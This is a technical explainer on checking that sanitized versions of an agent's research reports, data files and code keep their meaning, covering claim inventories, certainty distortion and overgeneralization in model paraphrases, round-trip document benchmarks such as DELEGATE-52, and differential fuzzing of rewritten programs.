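A claim inventory lists what must survive when a prose report is sanitized. It records each claim separately, with its numbers, the things it names (such as datasets and methods), the test conditions, its scope (the cases it covers) and how certain the writer was. A checker looks for each item in the sanitized version and marks it as kept, altered or lost. The checker also marks anything that appears only in the sanitized version as added.

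### An inventory for one sentence

Suppose the agent wrote "The new schedule raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.8% in 8 runs, perhaps only for models under 1 billion parameters." A paraphraser turns this into "The new schedule improves accuracy by nearly two points."

| Item | Original | Paraphrase | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rises | Kept |
| Size of the gain | 1.8 points | "Nearly two points" | Altered |
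| Exact values | 71.0% and 72.8% | None | Lost |
| Number of runs | 8 | None | Lost |
| Size limit | Under 1 billion parameters | None | Lost |
| Certainty about the limit | "Perhaps" | None | Lost |
| Tense | "Raised", in these runs | "Improves", in general | Altered |

The paraphrase sounds right, but only one of the seven items survives unchanged.

The inventory should record which claim each hedge qualifies. Here "perhaps" qualifies the size limit. "The new schedule perhaps improves accuracy" also contains one hedge, but applies it to the gain, which the agent reported without reservation.

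The checker has to go through the original's list to find what the paraphraser altered or lost, and through the sanitized version to find what the paraphraser added, such as a recommendation to use the schedule for every model. Before marking an item as lost, the checker should search the rest of the report, since a detail like the number of runs may still be in the results table.

Checking only the numbers misses other changes in meaning. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes a pilot in which models produced 28 whole-paper rewrites, none of which passed the checks. The rewrites changed hedges, qualifications about novelty, or whether the writers had achieved something or only intended to. In the running example, "we plan to repeat this at 7 billion parameters" might become "we repeated this at 7 billion parameters", with the number intact.

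Passing automated checks is also weak evidence that a deletion is valid. In the same work, a human auditor examined 20 deletions that the checks had accepted and judged six invalid. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The only auditor was also one of the authors.

People also disagree about what counts as a change. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) had four language researchers compare scientific claims with rewritten versions and judge whether the meaning was the same. They said it was in 81.8% of judgments, but individual researchers marked between 4.7% and 32.7% of claims as changed. If different people check two sanitizers' outputs, a difference in the results may come from the checkers, so the same people should check both. Narrow questions, such as whether the number of runs is still stated, would probably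 also produce more agreement than a general question about meaning.

### Lost numbers and names

A program can check for missing numbers and names in thousands of texts. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* while testing detectors of AI-written text. They had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. The models reduced each abstract to bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract.

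The rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning but lost many details. Cosine similarity, a numerical measure of how alike two texts are, averaged between 0.899 and 0.946 depending on the version, compared with 0.109 for pairs of unrelated abstracts. On average, the worst version kept 74.8% of numerals and the best kept 90.4%. For capitalized terms, mostly names and abbreviations, the average ranged from 70.4% to 87.0%.

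These averages flatter the models, because an abstract with no numerals automatically scored 100%. About 32% of the abstracts had none. Removing them from the worst version's average gives

(0.748 − 0.323) / (1 − 0.323) ≈ 0.63

so this version kept only 63% of the numerals in abstracts that had any. The same correction gives the last column below.

| | Reported average | Abstracts with nothing to lose | Corrected average |
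|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 74.8% to 90.4% | 32.3% | 63% to 86% |
| Capitalized terms | 70.4% to 87.0% | 13.7% | 66% to 85% |

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, kept the fewest capitalized terms, and Qwen2.5, from September 2024, kept the most. Shorter output does not fully explain the lost details, since 63.7% of the rewrites were longer than their originals. Two people read 80 of the rewrites and found that the models had added background and claims of significance. One rewrite described a laboratory procedure that the original never mentioned, and another dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase. The readers did not estimate how common such changes were.

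This count is only a first screen. It treats 0.37 as lost if the rewrite gives 37%, and it would count both figures as preserved if the rewrite wrongly said that accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.0%. Rewriting from bullet points is harsher than ordinary paraphrasing, because the model can only guess at details the bullets omit. The models were also writing for general readers within a 250-word limit, which encourages them to leave out details. The rates are therefore most relevant to reports that are sanitized by being summarized and written up again.

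### Changes in certainty

A paraphrase can keep every number and still present a guess as a fact. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion. Write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For each pair of texts,

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than the original and negative when it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, so a slight change counts as much as a large one.

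Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a word such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased every sentence. The models also rewrote the scientific sentences as a newspaper would and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed.

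| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The first column is the most relevant to sanitizing, because the prompt for this task told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A sanitizer would probably give the same instruction, since the purpose is to replace the original wording. But this instruction also forces the model to find substitutes for words like "may" and "suggests".

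Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, but on radiology it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama was balanced on science and lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology. Apart from GPT-5.4 nano, the models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

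Using a larger model helped only in some cases. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its nano version. Larger models did not consistently do better on radiology paraphrases.

Someone might paraphrase a text several times to remove more of an agent's wording. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific sentences, most of the change in certainty came from the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, the change kept growing, always towards more certainty. Claude Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The radiology text contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the scientific text, which may have given the models more hedges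 to weaken at each step. A report with many hedges could also become more certain with each paraphrase.

### How far to trust the automatic judge

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, made all these judgments. The researchers showed it the two texts without identifying the original, and it compared them on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

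To check the automatic judge, Belem and colleagues had people rate 240 of the pairs on the same scale. After exclusions, 129 annotators remained, each of whom rated 20 pairs. Their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Belem and colleagues then compared each annotator's ratings with the average of the others. The correlation was 0.34 for a typical annotator and 0.47 for the judge, so the judge matched the average rating better than one person usually did.

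Low agreement between individuals does not make the average useless. Each pair had about 11 ratings. If one reader's ratings have reliability r, the average of k readers has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Treating alpha as r gives 11 × 0.25 / (1 + 10 × 0.25), or about 0.79. The consensus is therefore a reasonable standard, although a single reader's judgment is not.

These figures support comparisons over hundreds of sentences, such as whether one sanitizer raises certainty more often than another, but not a verdict on any one sentence. If the judge flags a paraphrase for overstating the agent's confidence in the size limit, someone still has to read both versions to check. Averaging also doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors, such as rating a particular phrase as more confident than people do.

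The judge has a noise floor as well. In a trial with an earlier prompt, it compared 100 pairs that the researchers had written to express equal certainty, and reported a change in 13. It caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases and 91 of 100 deliberate increases, or 95% overall. If those error rates held for the main experiment, then

true share ≈ (reported share − 0.13) / (0.95 − 0.13)

This correction would reduce the range for scientific paraphrases from 37.5–64% to about 30–62%. The 12.5% for GPT-5.4 nano's simplified radiology sentences would be indistinguishable from no change. The correction is rough, because the test pairs differed in only a few words and were probably easier to judge than real paraphrases. But it suggests that the judge's false alarms don't fully explain the large figures.

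Evaluators who build their own judge should have it compare the original and the paraphrase side by side. Belem and colleagues also tried older classifiers that score each text separately. One classifier gave a sentence 0.997 when it said that findings "suggested" the importance of something, and 0.999 when it said that they "strongly support" it. The first score was already so high that the stronger wording could hardly raise it.

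### Conclusions that become too broad

Paraphrasing can also broaden a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for changes from a specific group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation. "The new schedule improves accuracy" is an example of the first two changes, and "Teams should use the new schedule" is an example of the third.

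One example concerns the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original authors concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than a placebo at improving blood-sugar control through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. They also concluded that it had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood-sugar control in young people with the disease. An inventory would list the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks, the other treatments and the lack of effect on body mass index as lost.

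Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 drew a broad conclusion. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so 26 to 73 percentage points more often, depending on the prompt. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries drew broad conclusions from 40 of the 100 abstracts, twice as many as the originals, and the test was too small to show whether this was chance.

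Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for a medical digest. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, though the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to more than double. A human editor who knows the field may therefore paraphrase more safely than these models, which date from early 2025 or before.

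Newer models still show a similar tendency. When the five models in the certainty study worked on 500 whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original. They raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat this as initial evidence because they had not checked the whole-abstract version of their judge against human ratings in the same way.

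### Whether better instructions help

Telling the paraphraser to be careful can reduce changes in certainty, but many remain. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, make nothing up, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. The certainty instruction also made increases and decreases about equally common.

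Peters and Chin-Yee tried a similar idea and got a worse result. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek had drawn broad conclusions at a rate 26 percentage points above that of the original abstracts, and the instruction widened the gap to 67 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its gap fell from 11 points to 4.

The two studies also had conflicting results on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. In the summaries, a temperature of zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7. In the paraphrases, removing the randomness increased certainty distortion for every model. The studies' different tasks and models may explain the conflict, so a setting that worked in another experiment needs testing on the artifacts being sanitized.

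Asking for lighter changes may not be enough either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models significantly altered the meaning. The study used essays, not research reports, but the finding is a reason to check even a sanitized version that looks almost identical to the original.

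A more promising approach is to compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that fail the comparison. Belem and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it. If a sanitizer works this way, evaluators should measure the loss with checks that the sanitizer has not used.

### When a changed hedge matters

A checker can test whether a changed hedge matters by asking when it would alter a decision. Most of these changes could be harmless, since a competent reader knows that results are uncertain and might not be misled by a missing "may". Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that some broad statements are justified and useful.

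Suppose adopting the schedule gains G if it works and costs L if it fails. Adopting is worthwhile if the probability that it works is above

L / (G + L)

With the earlier payoffs of +100 and −60, this break-even probability is 60/160, or 37.5%. If failure costs 140, it is 58.3%.

Suppose two teams have 7-billion-parameter models, and each faces a different one of the two costs of failure. Both read the agent's wording, "perhaps only for models under 1 billion parameters", and estimate a 45% chance that the schedule will work at their size. Suppose also that this estimate is correct. The table shows what happens if a paraphraser drops only the "perhaps", or drops the whole remark.

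| Wording | Belief that it works | Team that risks 60 | Team that risks 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps only under 1 billion" | 45% | Adopts, expects +12 | Declines, gets 0 |
| "Only under 1 billion" | 10% | Declines, loses 12 | Declines, loses nothing |
| No limit mentioned | 85% | Adopts, loses nothing | Adopts, loses 32 |

Changing a hedge does harm only if it moves the reader's belief across the break-even point. Many changes are therefore harmless, as the objection says, and the share of sentences with changed certainty overstates the damage. But the objection fails as a general rule, because each change in this example harms one team and not the other. Dropping the "perhaps" makes the first team give up a worthwhile experiment, so overconfidence in the new method is not the only danger. Because changes in either direction can do harm, the errors don't cancel out when a prompt makes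 increases and decreases in certainty equally common.

Evaluators will often not know the payoffs. A scale from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) offers a rough substitute. It grades a claim by the repair it needs:

| Score | Repair | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The missing details do not meaningfully change the takeaway |
| 2 | Append | A condition is missing, but restoring it would barely change the takeaway |
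| 3 | Revise | The claim is too broad or too certain, but is defensible once qualified |
| 4 | Recast | The claim is clear-cut where the evidence calls for a much narrower or mixed one |
| 5 | Replace | The claim is so misleading that qualifications cannot rescue it |

"The new schedule improves accuracy by nearly two points" would probably score 3, since restoring the runs and the size limit would make it accurate. The score separates this error from a harmless omission without anyone having to estimate a payoff. But like any fixed error score, it is the same for every reader. The scale also grades only the claims that appear in the paraphrase, so evaluators need other tests to detect ideas the paraphraser dropped entirely.

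How much a hedge changes a belief also depends on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people short conclusions from psychology and medicine, worded as general statements, in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople found the general statements more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A test on scientists alone could therefore underestimate the loss if another AI agent will use the sanitized report to plan the next experiment.

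## Checking long documents and data files by round trips

Drawing up a claim inventory is too tedious for a ledger with hundreds of entries or a results file with thousands of rows. A round trip automates the comparison. It applies a transformation and then its inverse, which should return the starting document unchanged, so any difference is damage. The idea comes from machine translation, where people translate a text into another language and back, then compare the result with the original.

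In April 2026, Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) based on this method. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, crystallography files and music notation. The researchers wanted to know whether people can safely delegate document editing to language models. Using a model to sanitize a data file carries a similar risk, because the model may damage content it was supposed to leave alone.

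### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

One of the test documents is an accounting ledger from an organization named Hack Club, which IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* also uses as its example. The test has five steps:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger.
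3. A program parses the original and the returned ledger, which means breaking each into structured parts, such as entries with a date, an amount and a category.
4. The program compares the parts and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means that all the content it checks has survived.
5. The returned ledger becomes the starting document for a different pair of edits.

Ten round trips make 20 edits. The program always compares the latest version with the first, so the score reflects all the damage up to that point.

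The new session in step 2 prevents the model from copying the original from earlier in the conversation. Philippe Laban, one of the researchers, said in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the models do not know whether a step is forward or backward. A person who had just split the ledger would know, and would probably remember some of the entries.

The instructions must also make it possible to restore the original exactly. Sorting a document's sections, for example, loses their original order. The researchers often solved this by telling the model to record such information in a separate file for the inverse edit to use.

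The full benchmark has 310 starting documents, each with five to ten pairs of edits. Each document has 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or up to about 3,800 words of English prose. Each task also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files, because real work folders contain such files.

### Why general similarity scores are too coarse

Writing a parser for every kind of document takes time, so the researchers tested whether a general scoring method would be good enough. They rescored 9,851 returned documents in several ways. Some methods counted matching characters or word sequences, and others used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Two language models also rated how well each returned document matched its original.

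GPT-5.4 as a judge was the best of these methods. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the domain-specific scores, where 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order. Squared, that means one ranking accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. But many of the returned documents were much too short or too long, and any method can mark those down. Among the roughly 4,600 documents within 20% of the original length, the correlation fell to 0.474, or 22% of the variation. No other method did better on these harder cases.

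The general methods made two kinds of mistake. Character and word matching gave low scores to documents with harmless layout changes. Embeddings and judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. For example, if a payment of 1,250 in a ledger becomes 1,520, almost every character is still correct and the subject is unchanged, but the accounts no longer balance. Nakajima and Mizuno's rewritten abstracts had the same problem.

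A low correlation does not prove that the domain-specific score is better, because the researchers also designed that score. They tested it by removing parts of documents. If they removed 20 of 100 parts, the score had to fall to 80 or below. This test shows that the score responds to missing content, but not that it correctly weights a wrong amount or date. The main argument for the score is that it checks individual entries, which are what a ledger's user needs.

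### Results for 19 models

The researchers tested 19 models. On average, the documents had lost half their score after 20 edits. The three best models did much better, but they still lost an average of 25 points:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

Python programs were the exception, with an average loss of less than 1% according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from May 2026. VentureBeat reported that Python was the only domain in which most models scored at least 98 at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains. These scores measure the content of the files, so separate tests are needed to check whether a rewritten program still behaves like the original.

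Scores varied by kind of document even after one round trip. GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files, 95.6 on code and configuration files, 91.5 on structured records such as ledgers, and 89.9 on everyday documents such as recipes. It did better on repetitive documents with many numbers and worse on natural prose, so a table of training runs is probably safer to give to a model than the report that discusses it. But the differences were modest, and some rows may be wrong even when the average score is high.

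Scores fell further for longer documents. The researchers took one document of about 10,000 tokens from each of five domains, made shorter versions by removing entries, and had GPT-5.4 perform the same edits on every version. The 1,000-token versions scored 97.3 after one round trip and 91.4 after ten, while the 10,000-token versions fell from 90.1 to 59.9. The effect of length was less regular after a single round trip, when the 6,000-token versions scored 98.7, higher than the shortest ones. This is not surprising with only five documents at each length. The running example's 2,000 lines of training code could easily come to 20,000 tokens, twice the length of the longest documents in this experiment.

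Irrelevant files also did more harm as the number of edits grew. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. A sanitizer can avoid this problem by giving the model only the file that needs changing.

The newest models in the test date from March 2026, and their successors may do better. Laban told VentureBeat that OpenAI's GPT models had gone from below 20 to around 70 in 18 months, and that scores could soon approach the maximum if this continued. Other recent benchmarks still find weaknesses in document editing. *DocOps* (2026) sets 210 tasks that also check whether an agent preserves the rest of the document, and reports that performance fell substantially when agents had to keep track of more steps. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word. Many struggled with single operations, and even the strongest did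 worse when it had to combine several. Neither benchmark uses round trips, so neither can be used to update the scores in the table.

### Rare large failures

Most round trips return a document almost intact and a few ruin a large part of it, even though the average scores decline smoothly. The researchers counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused at least 80% of the damage for every model.

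| Model | Runs with a critical failure within 2 edits | Within 20 edits | Share of all damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 81% |

This makes the average loss misleading for any single document. Claude Opus lost an average of 5.8 points in the first round trip. If critical failures caused 86% of the damage there too, roughly one document in seven lost about 36 points and the others lost less than one point each. A user would usually see either a nearly perfect file or a badly damaged one.

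Small tests can easily miss such failures. Evaluators need 21 documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure with Claude Opus, and 45 with Gemini, based on the earlier calculation for rare failures.

### Deletion and corruption

A damaged document may have lost content, or it may contain content that is wrong. The researchers separated these two kinds of damage by counting parts. Write n for the number of parts in the original, m for the number in the returned document, and s for the score as a fraction. Then

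coverage = m/n, or 1 if m is larger than n

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

Suppose a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 98, and five of those have wrong amounts. If every entry counts equally, the score is 0.93. Coverage is 0.98, so deletion accounts for 0.02 of the loss and corruption for 0.05.

In the 38 domains where this count made sense, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage by the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models did most of their damage by altering content rather than deleting it.

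The exact split between deletion and corruption is uncertain. If a model drops two of 100 entries and invents two others, the count stays at 100 and the whole loss appears as corruption. The researchers also labelled individual failures by type, which showed a smaller gap between models. Deletion made up 28% to 43% of failures, and corruption was still more common for every model.

An AI company executive interviewed by IT Brew recommended checking the word count of documents that should not change. This easily catches missing pages or rows, but not a model replacing one amount with another. As models improve, silent errors like this may therefore make up a larger share of the remaining damage.

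### What the scores imply for one sanitizing pass

A sanitizer usually edits a file once and does not reverse the edit. The score after one round trip is the closest available figure, but it covers two edits. If both do equal harm, each keeps the square root of the total. For Claude Opus this gives

√0.942 ≈ 0.971

or a score of about 97.1 per edit. The corresponding figure is 98.4 for Gemini and 97.1 for GPT-5.4. But the round trip does not reveal which edit did the damage. The first edit may have been perfect, in which case all the harm came from an inverse edit that a sanitizer would never perform. The first edit may also have done more than half of the harm.

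It would be a mistake to use these figures to predict the result of many edits. If every round trip kept 94.2% of what was left, ten would give

0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

The measured score was 73.1. Working backwards from this later score is just as misleading, because a steady decline would mean a loss of only 3.1 points in the first round trip, about half of the measured 5.8.

One likely reason is that some documents are much easier to damage than others. Suppose three quarters of the documents are never damaged, and the rest lose 23.2% of their remaining content on each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.2, as before. After ten it is 76.8, because the vulnerable documents have little content left to lose and the others are intact.

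Repetition is another reason. Since each document had only five to ten pairs of edits, some pairs occurred twice within ten round trips. To test the effect, the researchers had models repeat a single pair ten times. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it made different edits to the same documents. A model seems to do most of its damage when it makes a new kind of edit, so passing a file through several different sanitizing steps may be riskier than repeating one step.

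The test conditions also differ from those a careful sanitizer would work under. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps. In one version of the experiment, the models had only basic tools for reading and writing files and running Python, and they scored about 6 points lower than without tools. Laban told VentureBeat that models were not good enough at writing a suitable program for each kind of file, and often rewrote whole files instead. He recommends narrow tools, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger.

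Microsoft also argues that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools. This is plausible, because a program that moves an entry without retyping it cannot change the amount. But the follow-up includes no measurements of such systems, so it does not show how much damage they prevent.

### Errors that a round trip misses

The method's largest weakness is that it checks the restored document, while users receive the intermediate, sanitized version. Suppose the agent's results table lists the schedule and accuracy of 16 training runs, one per row. A sanitizer splits the table into one file per schedule, but puts a run with the new schedule and an accuracy of 72.9% in the old schedule's file. The average for the old schedule rises from 71.0% to 71.2%, the average for the new one stays at about 72.8%, and the gain shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.6. If the misplaced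 row still names its schedule, merging the files restores the original table exactly. The round trip therefore scores 100, although anyone using the two files would calculate the wrong gain.

Some damage seems to disappear during the round trips, although the researchers think an inverse edit is unlikely to cancel an error by chance. In their figures, the drops in score during Claude Opus's runs added up to an average of 30.9 points, but the final score was 26.9 points below 100, so later round trips must have recovered about 4 points. These figures don't measure how many errors appeared and vanished within a single round trip, which is the case that matters most for sanitizing.

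A model can also get a high score by doing less than the instruction asked. If it returns the ledger unsplit, there is nothing to merge, so no errors arise. The researchers had GPT-5.4 examine 12,409 edits for such shortcuts. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of cases, but only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

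Many sanitizing operations have no inverse. Nobody can reconstruct the agent's exact wording from a paraphrase or restore a comment that the sanitizer deleted. Round trips therefore suit changes of form, such as splitting a table, renaming its columns or converting it to another format, but they cannot test whether a paraphrase has kept a hedge. If a sanitizer is supposed to remove hidden comments, recovering them intact would be a sign that it had failed, so the parser has to ignore anything that the sanitizer should remove.

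The score also depends on what the parser reads. If the parser reads numbers but not units, a column's units can change from percent to fractions of a percent without lowering the score. Like other fixed error scores, this score doesn't account for which entries matter to the user's decision.

### Using round trips on an agent's files

Evaluators can build a version of the test for their own files. Laban told VentureBeat that this requires reversible edits that resemble their real work, a parser for their documents, and a function that compares two parsed documents. The researchers reused existing parsing software for 30 of the 52 domains.

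For the results table, the forward edit could split the runs into separate files by schedule and convert accuracies from percentages to fractions. The inverse could merge the files and convert the accuracies back. The parser would identify each run by a number and read its schedule, accuracy and units. The test should use the same kinds of edits that the sanitizer will perform, on files of similar length.

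Evaluators should check the middle files as well. The original table determines which eight runs belong in each file and what their accuracies should be, so a short program can compare every value directly. This would catch the misplaced run without any inverse edit. Direct comparison is the better test whenever a program can work out the correct result in advance. Round trips are more useful when it can't, for example when a model has to sort free-text notes into categories and several arrangements would be acceptable. Evaluators can then check the returned notes for lost or altered text, but someone still has to read a sample of the middle files to judge whether the categories make sense.

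## Checking rewritten code for new bugs

A rewriter must preserve a program's behaviour, but it changes the text on purpose, so the text comparison used in a round trip is not a suitable check. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every permitted input.

Suppose a trusted model rewrites the function that sets the learning rate. The rate rises for the first 500 steps and then falls steadily until training ends. To work out how fast the rate falls, the function divides by the number of steps after the first 500. A run of exactly 500 steps has none left, so the agent included a line to avoid dividing by zero. The trusted model deletes this line because it looks redundant.

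### Four checks and what they miss

The weakest check is whether the program runs. This catches misspelled commands and missing files, but a program can run to the end and still give wrong answers. The check can also miss problems that appear only at certain settings. The rewritten function runs normally for every length of training except 500 steps, so a test at any other length would miss the problem.

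Passing the existing tests is stronger evidence. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so it covers only cases that someone thought of. If the agent tested its function with 1,000 and 100,000 steps, the rewritten version passes. Tests can also fail when nothing is wrong. *SemaDiff* (2026) points out that they often depend on details such as a function's name, which a rewriter may have good reason to change.

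A model can write more tests, but many of them may be useless. Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, had models build a test suite for a web application before rewriting it. Using mutation testing, which introduces small faults into a program to see whether any test fails, they found that nearly 40% of the models' unit tests ran the code without checking it effectively. Evaluators can grade their own tests the same way. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that model-written tests changed a lot after large cosmetic edits, while small edits that altered the code's meaning often went unnoticed.

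Differential fuzzing is stronger still. It runs the original and rewritten programs on thousands of generated inputs and compares their outputs. The original's output serves as the reference, so nobody has to know the right output in advance. A fuzzer would expose the deleted line as soon as it tried 500 steps, but it misses any fault its inputs don't trigger.

Only a proof of equivalence covers every permitted input. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Proofs are possible for particular programs, but *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) says the methods do not scale. Fuzzing is therefore likely to be the strongest practical check for 2,000 lines of training code, although someone might prove equivalence for a short function like the one above.

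Having a model compare both versions takes less work than any of these checks except the first, but it is unreliable. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking flagged 197 of 217 rewrites as changing the program's behaviour, and experts agreed on only 64. They agreed on all 20 rewrites that the model cleared, so a clear result was informative but rare. The experts judged from the changed lines alone, so some of the other 133 warnings may have been justified.

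### How differential fuzzing works

DIFUZZI is a fuzzing tool for Python and Java. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the original program and an example input, then writes a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a program that searches a sorted list, the generator produces sorted lists and a number to look for, which is sometimes in the list and sometimes not.
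2. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences. If any of them produces an error or an invalid input, the model repairs the generator, and the tool gives up after three failed attempts.
3. The tool runs both programs on each input and compares the results. It tracks which parts of the code have run and alters the inputs to reach the rest. By default it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds.

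The result is the share of inputs on which the programs agree. A score of 1 means that no input told them apart.

Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of programs. Among the pairs known to differ, it detected every difference that came from a single deliberate edit and 92% of those between independently written programs. Three language models acting as judges detected only 51% to 82% of the differences between independently written programs. They also reported some differences that did not exist. For each difference it detects, the tool supplies an input that produces it, so a person can confirm the result.

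A perfect score does not rule out new bugs. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, 2,000 random inputs have only an 18% chance of triggering it. Steering the inputs towards code that has not run yet should improve the odds. Another approach is to target the lines that changed. *DiffTestGen* (2026) does this with model-written tests and exposed a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of the code changes it examined. Many code changes are meant to alter behaviour, so this figure measures how often the method finds a difference, not how often changes introduce bugs.

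DIFUZZI compares only what a program returns or prints. It ignores changes to files, and the main product of a training program is usually a file of trained parameters. Evaluators would have to write code that loads the parameter files from the original and rewritten programs and compares them.

### Silent errors in 3,538 rewrites

The most direct evidence on silent errors comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026). They took 364 short Python problems with reference solutions from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, and asked six models to rewrite each solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. They told the models to return the original unchanged if unable to improve it safely.

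This produced 4,368 rewrites. The researchers removed 830 that did not compile or ran out of time, then ran each of the remaining 3,538 on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. They counted a rewrite as not equivalent if any output differed from the original's. The failure rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Roughly 26% of rewrites failed whether the goal was to simplify the program or to speed it up.

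The researchers then ran each benchmark's own tests on the failures. Of the 933 rewrites that were not equivalent, 202 passed every test, or 21.65%. The silent error rate is the share of all usable rewrites that were wrong and still passed:

(933 / 3,538) × (202 / 933) = 202 / 3,538 ≈ 5.7%

| Benchmark | Usable rewrites | Not equivalent | Of these, passed every test | Silent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
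| HumanEval | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 | 5.5% |
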